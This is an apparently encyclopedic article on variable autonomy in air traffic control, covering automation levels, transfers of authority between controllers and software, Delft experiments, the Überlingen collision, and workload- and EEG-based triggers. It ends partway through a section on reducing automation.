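# Variable autonomy in air traffic control: a step toward full autonomy, and what should trigger a transfer of authority

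## How air traffic control works and how its automation is graded

Variable autonomy in air traffic control means that the machines' share of the work, and the authority that goes with it, rises and falls during operations. Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and gets them to their destinations in an orderly way. Licensed controllers provide this service. Those in towers manage runways and taxiways, those in terminal units manage climbs and descents around airports, and those in en-route centres manage the long stretch in between.

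### Sectors, separation and clearances

An en-route centre divides its airspace into sectors and assigns a small team to each. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, sets out the team's duties in the *Team Position Responsibilities* section of its standing orders. The radar controller talks to pilots and uses radar to keep aircraft apart. The radar associate maintains the flight data, plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. European centres have a similar pair, an executive controller and a planning controller. The FAA holds both people responsible for separation and the whole team responsible for the sector. It does not strictly divide the work between positions, and the tasks are the same whether one, two or three people share them. Tasks therefore already move between people as staffing changes, even without automation.

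Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, either horizontally or vertically, which is called separation. The FAA's *Radar Separation* rules set the horizontal minimum in en-route airspace at 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres). It rises to 10 miles at 60,000 feet and above, and falls to 3 miles near airports, where the radar is close, and in some lower en-route airspace with good coverage. A small aircraft may need to stay 8 miles behind one of the largest types because of the larger aircraft's wake turbulence. The FAA's *Altitude Assignment and Verification* rules require 1,000 feet of vertical separation for most traffic up to 41,000 feet, and generally 2,000 feet for traffic at higher altitudes.

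A conflict is a predicted loss of separation between two aircraft. The controller resolves it by issuing a clearance, which is an instruction or permission to do something such as change level or heading. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from the basic course at NATS, the company that runs en-route control in the United Kingdom. The pilot of flight BAW123 wants to climb, but another flight, AEU666, is in the way above it. The controller can let BAW123 climb to 1,000 feet below AEU666 and hold it there, or turn AEU666 to pass behind BAW123, which can then climb all the way. The first option keeps BAW123 lower than its pilot wants, and the second makes AEU666 fly a longer route.

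NATS teaches its students to do more than meet the minimum. They should arrange traffic so that aircraft will stay separated even without further instructions, so that a failed radio or a moment's distraction does not bring two aircraft together. The instructors also grade planning, communication and coordination. Coordination means agreeing with the next sector where and at what level a flight will cross the boundary, and then keeping to the agreement, because resolving a conflict by breaking it only moves the problem into that sector.

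Controllers have many options for resolving a conflict. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, count about 70 possible headings for a single aircraft, in steps of five degrees, and about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. A turn that solves one conflict can create a worse one further along the route, so controllers plan for the whole sector and treat each pair of aircraft as part of that plan.

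All of this is tactical control, which manages particular flights over the next few minutes. Flow managers, by contrast, adjust routes and schedules across a large area so that demand does not exceed the capacity of sectors and airports. News about artificial intelligence in air traffic control often concerns flow management, as with SMART, the FAA's new advisory software for traffic managers. Its builder insisted in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that controllers will still keep the aircraft apart.

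### What machines do today

Software already does much of the work of predicting conflicts between aircraft. AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict-resolution tool* (2007) describes medium-term conflict detection, which calculates each aircraft's trajectory from its flight plan, its performance and the weather, then refines the forecast as it tracks the actual flight. When two trajectories come too close, the software notifies the planning controller. According to Flight International, trials at Maastricht, Malmö and Rome gave warnings up to 20 minutes ahead. That is enough time to plan. The older short-term conflict alert gives about 2 minutes' warning and serves as a safety net for conflicts that planning has missed.

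Detection tools of this kind leave the solution to the controller. The earlier software at the Maastricht centre of EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, identified potential conflicts but did not suggest how to resolve them (TU Delft, 2024). Since March 2024 the centre, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, has used a display called LORD that shows the controller the full range of safe and unsafe actions. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) traces the idea behind LORD through two decades of interface research. The idea is to draw the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict around the aircraft's present course, so that the controller, who still makes the choice, can see the open directions at a glance.

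No system in operation automates the controller's decision, as Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026. The closest they name is ARGOS, a prototype at Maastricht that is meant to propose solutions and, under certain conditions, carry them out. Their claim that today's tools predict flight paths and conflicts without suggesting what to do is a little too strong, because LORD's map of every safe action comes fairly close to a suggestion. In simulators, some machines already choose and issue clearances unaided. Mallard, an agent that Kent and colleagues are developing, tests every candidate solution on a simulated copy of the airspace, with shifting winds, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact, before choosing one.

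In July 2026, Zou and colleagues attributed the small number of tools in real use, after decades of research, to limited acceptance by controllers. Controllers often cannot see how a tool reached its answer, or find that the answer ignores operational constraints or does not fit the way they work. Computing speed is not the obstacle, since the researchers' own algorithm finds a conflict-free path through a Dutch sector in under 4 milliseconds on average.

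### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers commonly rate how much of a task a machine does on a ten-step scale that goes back to the American engineer Thomas Sheridan. The version below follows *Machine Learning and Cognitive Ergonomics in Air Traffic Management* (Kistan, Gardi and Sabatini, 2018), a paper from RMIT University in Melbourne and Thales, which makes air traffic systems.

| Level | Division of work |
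|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything |
| 2 | The machine offers alternatives |
| 3 | The machine narrows them to a few |
| 4 | The machine suggests one |
| 5 | The machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The machine carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | The machine carries it out and informs the person |
| 8 | The machine carries it out and informs the person only on request |
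| 9 | The machine carries it out and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The machine acts autonomously |

In the earlier example of BAW123 and AEU666, the controller at level 1 notices that the climb will lead to a conflict, works out that AEU666 should turn, and radios its pilot to do so. At level 5 the machine finds the conflict and proposes the same turn, but sends the instruction only after the controller accepts. At level 6 the machine proposes the turn with a countdown of, say, 30 seconds, and sends the instruction if the controller does nothing before the countdown ends. This countdown is the veto window, the time in which a person can stop an action that the machine has announced. At level 10 the machine turns AEU666 without involving the controller.

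The clearance is identical in all four cases. Levels 5 and 6 differ most in what happens when the controller is busy or inattentive. At level 5 the conflict goes unsolved, while at level 6 the system issues a clearance that nobody has checked. Kistan and colleagues thought levels up to 6 should be readily achievable in air traffic systems, provided that controllers have a highly visible, quick and foolproof way to abort what the machine proposes. They also warned against doing arithmetic with the level numbers, which only rank the categories. Level 8 is not twice as much automation as level 4, and the gap between 2 and 3 need not equal the gap between 8 and 9.

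An earlier National Research Council panel recommended a lower limit on automation in *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), written at the FAA's request. The panel accepted high automation of decisions where uncertainty and risk are small, but for riskier tasks it advised going no further than a suggested action, which is level 4. It was concerned that after a failure, a controller who had lost awareness of the traffic and whose manual skills had faded would respond more slowly in an emergency. A supervisor who no longer follows the situation well enough to take over is usually called "out of the loop".

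A single number also hides a good deal, because resolving a conflict is several tasks in a row. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, on the ground that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them. It has four stages:

- acquiring information, such as the positions and heights of aircraft;
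- analysing it, for instance by predicting trajectories and finding conflicts;
- deciding which clearance to give;
- acting, that is, getting the clearance to the aircraft.

Each stage can have its own level. With LORD, machines do most of the first two stages, offer something like level 2 support in the third and leave the fourth to the controller. The 1998 panel had already recognised that one scale would not fit everything. It kept the ten levels for decisions, graded information handling by the functions a system has, such as filtering, confidence estimates and integrity checks, and treated action as either manual or automatic. Because each stage can have its own level, variable autonomy can change some stages without changing the others. For example, a centre could raise only the deciding stage from level 4 to level 6 during a quiet night.

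The *Automation roadmap* from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, has a coarser scale of four levels, each describing the person's role. The *enhanced decision-maker* (level 1) makes every decision, with an overview of the feasible options from the machine. The roadmap's example is the solution space, so LORD fits this description well. The *director* (level 2) receives the machine's best solution, improves it where necessary and has the final say. The *supervisor* (level 3) chooses which tasks or situations the machine will manage, such as which aircraft it will guide, and can override it. The *safeguarder* (level 4) watches over a system that runs by itself within set limits. If the system detects that it risks leaving those limits, it suggests a return to level 3 or lower.

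These roles do not match Sheridan's levels neatly. A supervisor may hand ten flights to the machine and keep five, so one sector operates at two levels of automation at once, and no single number on Sheridan's scale can describe that. The safeguarder role, by definition, involves moving between levels. Because the safeguarder stands by as a fallback, the role also falls short of full autonomy, in which no person is needed to decide, approve or stand by.

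### Automation, autonomy and the two claims of 2018

Kistan and colleagues distinguish automation from autonomy, which Sheridan's scale does not. They define automation as performing well-defined tasks without human intervention by following fixed rules, with predictable results. One example in their paper is the collision avoidance equipment aboard airliners, which uses more than a thousand pages of explicit if-then rules to instruct one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. An autonomous system also performs tasks without human intervention, but its behaviour arises from its interaction with its surroundings. This behaviour includes reasoning, problem solving and machine learning, and it may differ from one occasion to the next even when the inputs are the same.

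Automated and autonomous systems differ partly in degree. In a comparison taken from a later National Research Council report, automated systems "sometimes" respond differently to identical inputs, while autonomous ones "usually" do. They differ more sharply in whether experience, as opposed to design, determines their behaviour, which it "never" does for automated systems and "usually" does for autonomous ones.

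The same paper also defines autonomy in a second, more practical sense, as the independence that people grant a system to carry out particular tasks in a particular environment, based on trust that it has earned or that they assume. A system can have one kind of autonomy without the other. A rule-based program allowed to issue clearances on its own has no autonomy in the first sense and a great deal in the second, while the reverse is true of a neural network that only ranks options for a controller. Variable autonomy mostly concerns the second sense, because the system's permission to act can change during a shift while its software stays the same. Kistan and colleagues likewise describe autonomy in a mixed team as varying when authority moves between the system and the people.

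In the conclusion of their paper, they made two claims about this movement, but they reported no experiment on either. The first is that variable autonomy is both "an important end-goal in its own right" and "a key transitory step towards the acceptance of fully autonomous systems". The second is that verification, validation and certification need to cover scenarios across the whole range of variable autonomy, as well as the conditions that "trigger the transfer of authority" and changes in autonomy. Their only example of such a condition is the degree of trust.

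The first claim is that variable autonomy is worth keeping permanently and is also a step toward full autonomy. Either half could be true without the other. The second half is also a claim about acceptance, which is separate from whether full autonomy would be safe. The second claim assumes that someone can name and measure the triggers for a transfer of authority, including trust. The open questions are whether variable autonomy is a goal, a step, both or neither, and which conditions are good enough to move authority from a controller to a machine and back again.

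## What variable autonomy is and what a transfer of authority transfers

A transfer of authority can take several forms. One controller turns off a tool that proposes clearances, another gives six flights to a computer, and a third lets a countdown run out. Each changes the division of work between person and machine differently, and a trigger that suits one change may be dangerous for another.

### What can change

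Five things can change during a shift:

- The level of automation. Software that waited for approval before sending a turn (level 5) starts sending it unless the controller objects in time (level 6).
- The stage of the task. Software that only found conflicts starts choosing the clearances too.
- The set of tasks. The controller goes on resolving conflicts but leaves routine transfers to the next sector to the software.
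- The set of flights. The computer takes the flights that cross the sector level, and the controller keeps those that climb or descend.
- The right to start a change. By day only the controller can change the arrangement, and at night the software can too.

*A Framework for Assessment of Autonomy Challenges in Air Traffic Management*, by Idris, Dao and colleagues at NASA, describes autonomy with a wider list of five dimensions, meant for the whole air traffic system. The automation level runs from human control through shared and supervisory control to machine control. The locus of control runs from a central ground service, through collaboration and delegation, to aircraft and operators that manage themselves. Combining these two scales gives 16 possible arrangements for any one function. The other three dimensions are the cognitive activity (close to the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues),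 how far an agent has learned the task, and how much uncertainty it can handle.

Learning and uncertainty concern an agent's abilities, while level and locus concern what it is permitted to do. The locus matters even in a study of ground control, because authority can pass from the controller to a pilot as well as to a machine on the ground.

### Who starts the change

In adaptable automation the person starts the change, in adaptive automation the machine does, and in hybrid schemes either can. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij's 2025 doctoral thesis at TU Delft, takes these definitions from earlier research. Adaptable automation is much easier to build because the person has to solve the hard problem of deciding when to switch. But deciding takes some of that person's attention, and people tend to keep the interesting tasks even where the machine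 would do better. De Rooij notes that the FAA recommends adaptable automation over a fixed level, and that a 2024 study by Rieth and colleagues with 126 controllers also supported it.

The experimental evidence is less one-sided. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reviewed laboratory studies in which volunteers did several tasks at once. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently when they could switch the automation on themselves. Harris and colleagues found that this advantage could reverse when workload jumped abruptly, and that tired people were less likely to switch the automation on. William Rouse, who worked on the idea from the 1970s, explained this by saying that someone with enough attention left to instruct an aid could probably do the task without it. If that holds for controllers, adaptable automation is weakest when they most need it.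 But none of the studies tested a sector full of traffic.

Inagaki also uses "adaptive" in a broader sense, for any reallocation that follows a criterion such as workload, performance or safety. He treats who applies the criterion as a separate question. His example of a reallocation that is not adaptive is a crew that has set up an automatic landing on one runway when the wind forces them to use the opposite one, which has no equipment for automatic landings. They have to fly the approach by hand, over mountains and with little time. Control moves from the machine to the crew, but not to make the flight safer or the work easier. Variable autonomy can therefore occur without any sensible trigger, because the machine cannot perform the landing.

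Inagaki's mathematical analysis of an engine failure during take-off suggests that the person should not always have the last word on a transfer of authority. The pilot should brake below a critical speed and continue above it, and has only one or two seconds to recognise the failure, decide and act. The model accounts for false alarms and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and compares the expected losses. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below the critical speed, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at that speed and the pilot may hesitate. Between these cases, who should have authority depends on the situation. Later experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as transferring authority did.

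Controllers usually have minutes where pilots on the runway have seconds, so the result carries over mainly to conflicts that someone notices late.

### Sharing control and trading it

Inagaki, following Sheridan, distinguishes two ways for a person and a machine to work on the same job: sharing control and trading it. In sharing, both work on one function at the same time. The machine can extend what the person can do, as power steering does, or reduce the person's effort, as when a car nudges the wheel to stay in its lane. The two can also divide the function, with the driver steering while the car holds its speed. In trading, one of them performs the whole function until control passes to the other.

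Trading requires a more capable machine than sharing does, because the machine must replace the person completely for as long as it has control. Sharing depends more on communication between the two, and Inagaki uses the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya to show what happens when that communication fails. The pilot had accidentally put the autopilot into the mode for abandoning a landing. He knew it was in that mode but kept trying to land without cancelling it properly. As the pilot pushed the aircraft down, the autopilot pushed it up, and each pushed harder against the other.

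Air traffic control has both shared and traded control. At level 5, the software proposes a clearance and the controller approves it, so they share the decision. A controller who hands a flight to a computer to manage all the way across the sector has traded control of that flight.

### Dividing work by function or by flight

Most plans for automating air traffic control divide the work by function. The machine performs certain functions for every flight and takes on more of them over the years. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, argue that this puts controller and machine in series, so the controller has to check what the machine produces. Checking a proposed clearance can take as long as finding one, or longer. As the machine takes on more functions, the controller mostly watches and gets out of practice.

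Their alternative is to divide the traffic. Each flight is assigned to either the controller or the computer, and the one assigned is responsible for every task on it. The two work in parallel, and the controller still does the whole job, but for fewer aircraft. Maastricht's ARGOS project follows the same idea, assigning routine flights to the computer and complex ones to the controller.

A made-up sector with ten aircraft illustrates the difference. Flights A to F cross it level, G and H are climbing, and I and J are descending. Three pairs of aircraft will come close to each other: A and B, F and G, and I and J.

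Suppose the centre divides the work by function, at level 5. The software proposes a clearance for each conflict, and the controller approves it or finds another. Authority is then mixed for all ten flights, because neither the software nor the controller has sole authority over any clearance.

Now suppose the centre gives the level flights, A to F, to the computer and leaves G to J with the controller, so every flight has a single holder. The computer separates A from B, and the controller separates I from J. A conflict between F and G is a mixed conflict because they have different holders. The controller can solve it by moving G, which requires no transfer of authority. But if the controller turns F while the computer still manages F's level, F receives instructions from both. The computer, which has detected the same conflict, may send F down just as the controller turns it, possibly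 into the path of another aircraft.

The controller can avoid this by taking F over completely before turning it. Another way is to give F to the controller from the start, which leaves each side with five flights and splits none of the three pairs. That works only while the forecast is correct. If the pilot of E asks for a higher level and the climb brings E close to H, there is a new mixed conflict.

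Controllers in Sweden made much the same objection to an assistant that offered to manage one flight and resolve its conflicts with three others. *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the small group at the study's workshop saw little value in the offer, because any of the other aircraft could ask for a new route at any time and upset the plan, and the controllers did not know how the assistant would react.

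### Two experiments at Delft

De Rooij and colleagues tried flight-based allocation with six working controllers from Maastricht. Each handled the same simulated traffic for 90 minutes, with 15 to 30 aircraft in the sector at once. Coloured labels suggested which flights to give to the computer, in a different pattern for each controller. The controllers could ignore the suggestions, and could delegate a flight or take it back at any time. The computer kept its own flights apart by changing their levels. It could not turn them or send them on a shortcut, and it left every mixed conflict to the controller.

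Most of the controllers largely ignored the suggestions and delegated freely. They held flights themselves for only 23% of the total flight time but issued 51% of the clearances, because they often took a flight only briefly. Across the six sessions, controllers held 116 flights for a minute or less, typically to give a shortcut that the computer could not give before handing the flight back. Most of these transfers happened because of a gap in the computer's abilities, without a formal trigger.

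Self-rated workload did not fall as the share of automated flights rose. All six participants also said that they paid less attention to the computer's flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them. Automated flights were shown in blue, and one participant was surprised by a conflict alert because the other aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft". The simulation had no wind, no radio and pilots who obeyed instantly. Six participants were too few for significance tests, so the researchers ran none.

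A second, larger experiment in de Rooij's thesis had 14 Maastricht controllers handle the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, once under each of two allocation schemes. This time the allocation was fixed, with about half the flights assigned to the controller and half to the computer. One scheme assigned flights by traffic flow, giving the computer those that changed level by less than 5,000 feet, plus traffic to and from Amsterdam. The other used a fast simulation to predict which flights would come near each other, and assigned both flights in each pair to either the controller or the computer.

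All eight short-term conflict alerts occurred under the flow scheme, each with a different controller. Under the interaction scheme, the controllers spent fewer of their separation checks on mixed pairs and more on pairs that they controlled themselves. Nine of the 14 controllers preferred the interaction scheme, two preferred the flow scheme and three had no preference. The total distance flown was practically the same under both schemes.

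The eight alerts occurred mainly because the computer repeatedly brought Amsterdam arrivals down too late. Nobody had programmed it with the agreement on how high those flights should be near the sector boundary. With that agreement, it would have avoided most of these conflicts under either scheme, so the alerts are weaker evidence for the interaction scheme than they appear. The experiment supports keeping interacting flights together, but it gives at least as much support to programming the computer with the same rules that the controllers follow.

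### Authority, responsibility and ability

Authority is the right to decide and act on a task or a flight at a given moment. Responsibility is being answerable for the outcome. Ability is having what the task requires, including skill, information and time. Research on human control of machines treats the three as separate but connected. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, relates them all to control and accountability.

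A transfer of authority transfers only the right to manage a flight. A controller can give a computer that right with one click, but doing so does not make the computer any more capable. Taking the flight back also does not restore the controller's knowledge of where it was going. Laws and company rules determine who is responsible, and they do not change from minute to minute. In the Delft experiments, the controller kept final responsibility for every flight, including those the computer was managing.

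A reasonable design rule is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The second Delft experiment violated both parts of this rule. The computer had authority over the Amsterdam arrivals but could not determine when they needed to descend. The controllers had to resolve conflicts between their own aircraft and the computer's, but they could not take over the computer's flights and could only steer their own around them. They disliked this and asked for a way to "nudge" the computer into starting a descent.

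In the first experiment, the controllers had the authority to take back any flight at any moment, but they had partly lost the ability to use it well because they had stopped watching the blue aircraft. This kind of mismatch between authority and ability is harder to notice, because nothing in the software's settings would show that a controller no longer knew the traffic situation well enough to step in.

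The reverse mismatch occurs at level 5 when the controller is too busy to approve a good solution, because the software then has the ability but not the authority.

### When the cockpit overrules the controller

Aviation already has a rule that briefly takes authority away from the controller. TCAS, the collision avoidance equipment aboard airliners, issues each crew a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

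Inagaki puts this system at level 4 on Sheridan's scale, a modest level of automation, because it proposes one action and cannot fly the aircraft. Yet its advisory outranks the controller's clearance. In the terms of Idris and colleagues, the locus of control moves from the ground to the cockpit while the level of automation stays the same. The level number therefore does not reflect this transfer of authority, which is one of the clearest in aviation.

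The *Investigation Report* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, states that the crew must follow the advisory without delay and report the manoeuvre to the controller. Checking with the controller first could leave no time to get out of the way. In a further passage, quoted by the aviation news service FlightGlobal, the investigators accept that a crew may have to depart from the controller's instructions until the conflict is over. Inagaki (2003) was slightly less strict, allowing pilots to disregard an advisory they were definitely sure was wrong.

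Under the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation rules, the controller stops being responsible for separating the aircraft once it leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, or once the crew reports one. The controller becomes responsible again when the crew reports that the aircraft is back on its clearance and the controller acknowledges this. This can also happen while the aircraft is still on its way back, if the controller issues a new clearance and the crew acknowledges it. Both sides therefore know when the exception has ended, which most proposals for variable autonomy do not ensure.

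The collision that made the rule famous happened on the night of 1 July 2002 above Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were following valid clearances, according to the aviation safety site SKYbrary, but their paths crossed at the same level. The controller, who worked for the Swiss company Skyguide, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. At about the same time, TCAS told them to climb. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), the controller received no answer and repeated the instruction 14 seconds later, and the crew then acknowledged it. One crew member pointed out that TCAS had told them to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. Meanwhile, the Boeing's crew followed their own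 TCAS advisory to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The trigger worked on both aircraft, but authority changed hands on only one. The Boeing's crew treated the advisory as overriding the controller, the Tupolev's crew did not, and the controller did not know about the advisory. The rules at the time allowed this confusion. The pilot James Albright writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012) that American regulations clearly told pilots to follow the advisory, while ICAO's did not address the question. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found ICAO's rules ambiguous and found that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

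There had been warnings before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that contradicted its advisory. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) described several events in which crews had responded poorly to advisories, including one in which the controller had instructed the opposite. EUROCONTROL was still preparing the bulletin when the Überlingen collision happened.

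The unclear rule was only one of the causes. The investigators directed their broadest criticism at Skyguide, which accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly. A clear order of precedence could have saved both aircraft despite the failures on the ground.

### A veto window that expires unseen

The collision avoidance rule applies when two instructions conflict. At level 6, the problem is different because the controller can transfer authority by doing nothing.

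Suppose the software finds a conflict and announces that it will turn one of the aircraft in 30 seconds unless the controller objects. The controller is busy for the next 40 seconds talking to the pilot of a third aircraft, who wants to divert because a passenger is sick. When the countdown ends, the software sends the turn, and the aircraft is already changing course when the controller looks back at the screen. It is unclear whether the controller or the software made the decision.

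A controller's silence is evidence of consent only if the controller had a real chance to object. A controller might stay silent after reading the proposal and agreeing with it, after reading it without having time to check it, or, as in the example, without ever seeing it. The software would log "no veto received" in all three cases, even though only the controller who agreed has decided anything.

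The software selected the turn, but the people who designed and approved the system had decided long before that silence would count as permission and that 30 seconds was long enough. The controller decided nothing about this turn but may still be responsible for it. This is the same mismatch between authority and ability as with the blue aircraft in Delft, since the controller had the authority to veto the turn but not the ability to do so within the 30 seconds.

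Designers already use such timers. Every exchange with the Swedish assistant that Lundberg and colleagues tested had one, and the assistant took a default action if the controller did nothing. This is clearly right in some settings. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns a pilot who is about to hit the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond. A pilot who fails to pull up is probably unconscious or disoriented, so the lack of response is a good sign that the machine should act. But a controller may be silent only because the radio is in use, which is normal in a busy sector.

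The countdown could stop while the controller is transmitting, or the system could require the controller to acknowledge having seen the proposal. Either fix would bring back part of the problem that level 6 was meant to solve, because the conflict would wait until the controller is free. That delay is acceptable for a conflict ten minutes away, but perhaps not for one two minutes away. A fixed 30-second window therefore seems a poor design, and its length should depend on how much time is left before the aircraft get too close.

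If the turn goes wrong, the question of blame falls under a principle of European aviation law called just culture. Organisations should not punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but they need not tolerate "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". The principle exists because people who fear punishment stop reporting mistakes, and then nobody learns from them. Since it covers omissions, a controller who failed to veto the turn while dealing with a sick passenger, as trained, should not be punished.

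In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, Baumgartner and Malakis (2023), both air traffic controllers, doubt that the present rules are enough. They ask who is to blame when a neural network gives a controller a peculiar suggestion and something goes wrong, and they point out that controllers receive no formal training in how such systems work or fail. If people are judged by what their training prepared them for, it is hard to blame controllers for mishandling a system that nobody taught them about, and responsibility shifts to the organisation that installed it.

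They worry mainly about machines whose reasoning nobody can follow, but the expired veto shows that the same difficulty arises with software that is easy to understand. Even if the software were a page of simple rules and its turn entirely predictable, the controller would still not have chosen that turn. Just culture protects an employee from punishment, but it does not settle who is answerable for the outcome, which is what people ask after an accident. It also does not bind anyone outside the system. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and children at Überlingen killed the controller who had been on duty on the night of the collision.

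## Triggers drawn from the traffic and from the controller's condition

In adaptable automation the controller can start a transfer of authority on a hunch, but in adaptive automation the trigger has to be a rule that software can check. Designers can sort these rules by the source of their information, as Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes did in 2012. For a controller on the ground, the main sources are the traffic, pending tasks, and the controller's measured performance and physiological signals.

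### Traffic and task load

The simplest trigger is the number of aircraft in the sector. The control system already has this number, so it can react to a change within seconds. It can also act ahead of time, because flight plans show which aircraft are about to enter.

A trigger based on the number of aircraft wrongly assumes that a given amount of traffic overloads every controller. Fifteen aircraft flying level on parallel routes may need less work than six climbing and descending through one another's altitudes. An experienced controller may also be comfortable with traffic that would overload a newcomer. Because the trigger doesn't account for either difference, some controllers get help they don't need, and others get none when they need it.

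Hilburn and colleagues tested this kind of trigger in 1997, in an experiment on decision aids for controllers. They compared adaptive help with keeping the aid always off or always on, and measured mental effort by pupil diameter. In heavy traffic, pupils were about equally wide whether the aid was always off or always on. The permanent aid may have brought no relief, or pupils may already have widened as far as they could. Later researchers cite the experiment as evidence that adaptive help can do better than an aid that is always off or always on.

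Task load is a closer measure of what the controller has to do. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, a prototype assistant for routine tasks. CODA combines traffic measures with a log of events such as first radio contacts, transponder code changes and handovers to the next sector.

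A log of this kind updates with every click, but it only covers work that leaves a trace. A controller studying a difficult crossing may touch nothing for half a minute and look idle, and an overwhelmed controller may also stop issuing clearances. Another problem is that once the trigger has fired and the software has taken over some tasks, the controller's task load falls, and the same rule then favours handing those tasks back. Without some safeguard, authority could switch back and forth every few minutes.

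### Measured performance

Performance triggers use reaction times, errors, or results on a second task that measures spare attention. They respond to what the person does, so they can distinguish between a newcomer and an expert in the same traffic. But as Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) point out in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, a drop in performance becomes measurable only "after the fact", when the person is already impaired. Highly automated work also produces few actions to measure, so performance may not show whether a controller who has watched a screen for 20 minutes without touching it is attentive or half asleep.

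One way to act earlier is to judge the quality of a controller's decisions before they cause trouble. *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this approach in a simplified air traffic simulation. The software proposed solutions to conflicts once a controller had made too many decisions that complicated their own traffic. More support led to more frustration and lower acceptance, and workload ratings did not improve. This trigger has an obvious social drawback, because offering help implies that the controller has made poor decisions. It can also misfire when a controller accepts a complication now to avoid a worse one later.

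David Kaber and colleagues studied which part of the work adaptive help should change. Their simulation of approach control could automate any one of the four stages described earlier, from acquiring information to acting. In work for NASA in 2002, they found that the benefit depended on the stage, and that people adapted better to changes in acquiring information and carrying out actions than to changes in analysis and decisions. One likely reason is that people who take back the decisions have to reconstruct a plan they didn't make, while taking back a task like sending messages requires much less of this.

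The same group wanted to use situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, as a trigger. *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation*, by Kaber and colleagues, describes an attempt to develop a suitable measure. The standard way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation and ask the controller about the traffic. This is impossible with real aircraft, so an operational trigger would have to infer awareness from something else, such as eye movements.

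### More help when workload is high

Body signals are attractive as triggers because they can be measured continuously without giving the controller an extra task. The most studied is the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested an EEG trigger with 12 student controllers who were finishing three years of training in Toulouse. Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. Software used these samples to identify which changes in that student's brain rhythms distinguished hard traffic from easy, and to set a personal threshold. It then averaged the signal over 30 seconds and switched on a set of aids whenever the average exceeded the threshold.

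The aids hid non-critical alarms and irrelevant aircraft, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, and made conflict alerts more conspicuous. Because none of them chose or issued a clearance, the experiment provides evidence about when to change a display, but only indirect evidence about when to transfer authority over flights.

Each student worked two 15-minute scenarios that went from easy to hard, one with the trigger active and one without the aids. The aids came on more often in the hard part than in the easy part. During the hard part, the EEG workload index was lower with the aids than without them (p = 0.04). The students also operated the interface faster with the aids over the scenario (p = 0.045). Both results are only just significant at the usual 0.05 level. The students' own workload ratings, which covered the whole scenario, did not differ significantly (p = 0.068).

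Nobody in the experiment had the aids on all the time or at random moments, so the students may have benefited from having a better display, regardless of when it appeared.

The accuracy of the trigger also matters. On the calibration data, the software classified workload correctly 75% of the time on average. If it is equally accurate for high and low workload, and a controller is overloaded for 10 minutes out of 100, it will detect 7.5 of those 10 minutes and give false alarms during 22.5 of the other 90. The aids will then be on for 30 minutes, and the controller will not need them for three quarters of that time.

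Averaging over 30 seconds should be more accurate, since Aricò and colleagues cite earlier research that reached 95% accuracy with about that much signal. Even then, the aids in this example would be on for 14 minutes, 4.5 of them needlessly. That does little harm when the aid is a highlight on a screen, but needlessly transferring six flights could do much more.

They found only one earlier test in a comparably realistic setting, by Abbass and colleagues, who combined EEG with traffic measures. Its four controllers felt they performed better with adaptive help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

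### Less automation when attention drops

Di Flumeri and colleagues used EEG to reduce automation when the controller's attention faded. They tested 14 professional controllers from ENAV, Italy's air traffic control provider. Each supervised simulated arrivals and departures at Munich for 45 minutes under fixed high automation and 45 minutes under adaptive automation.

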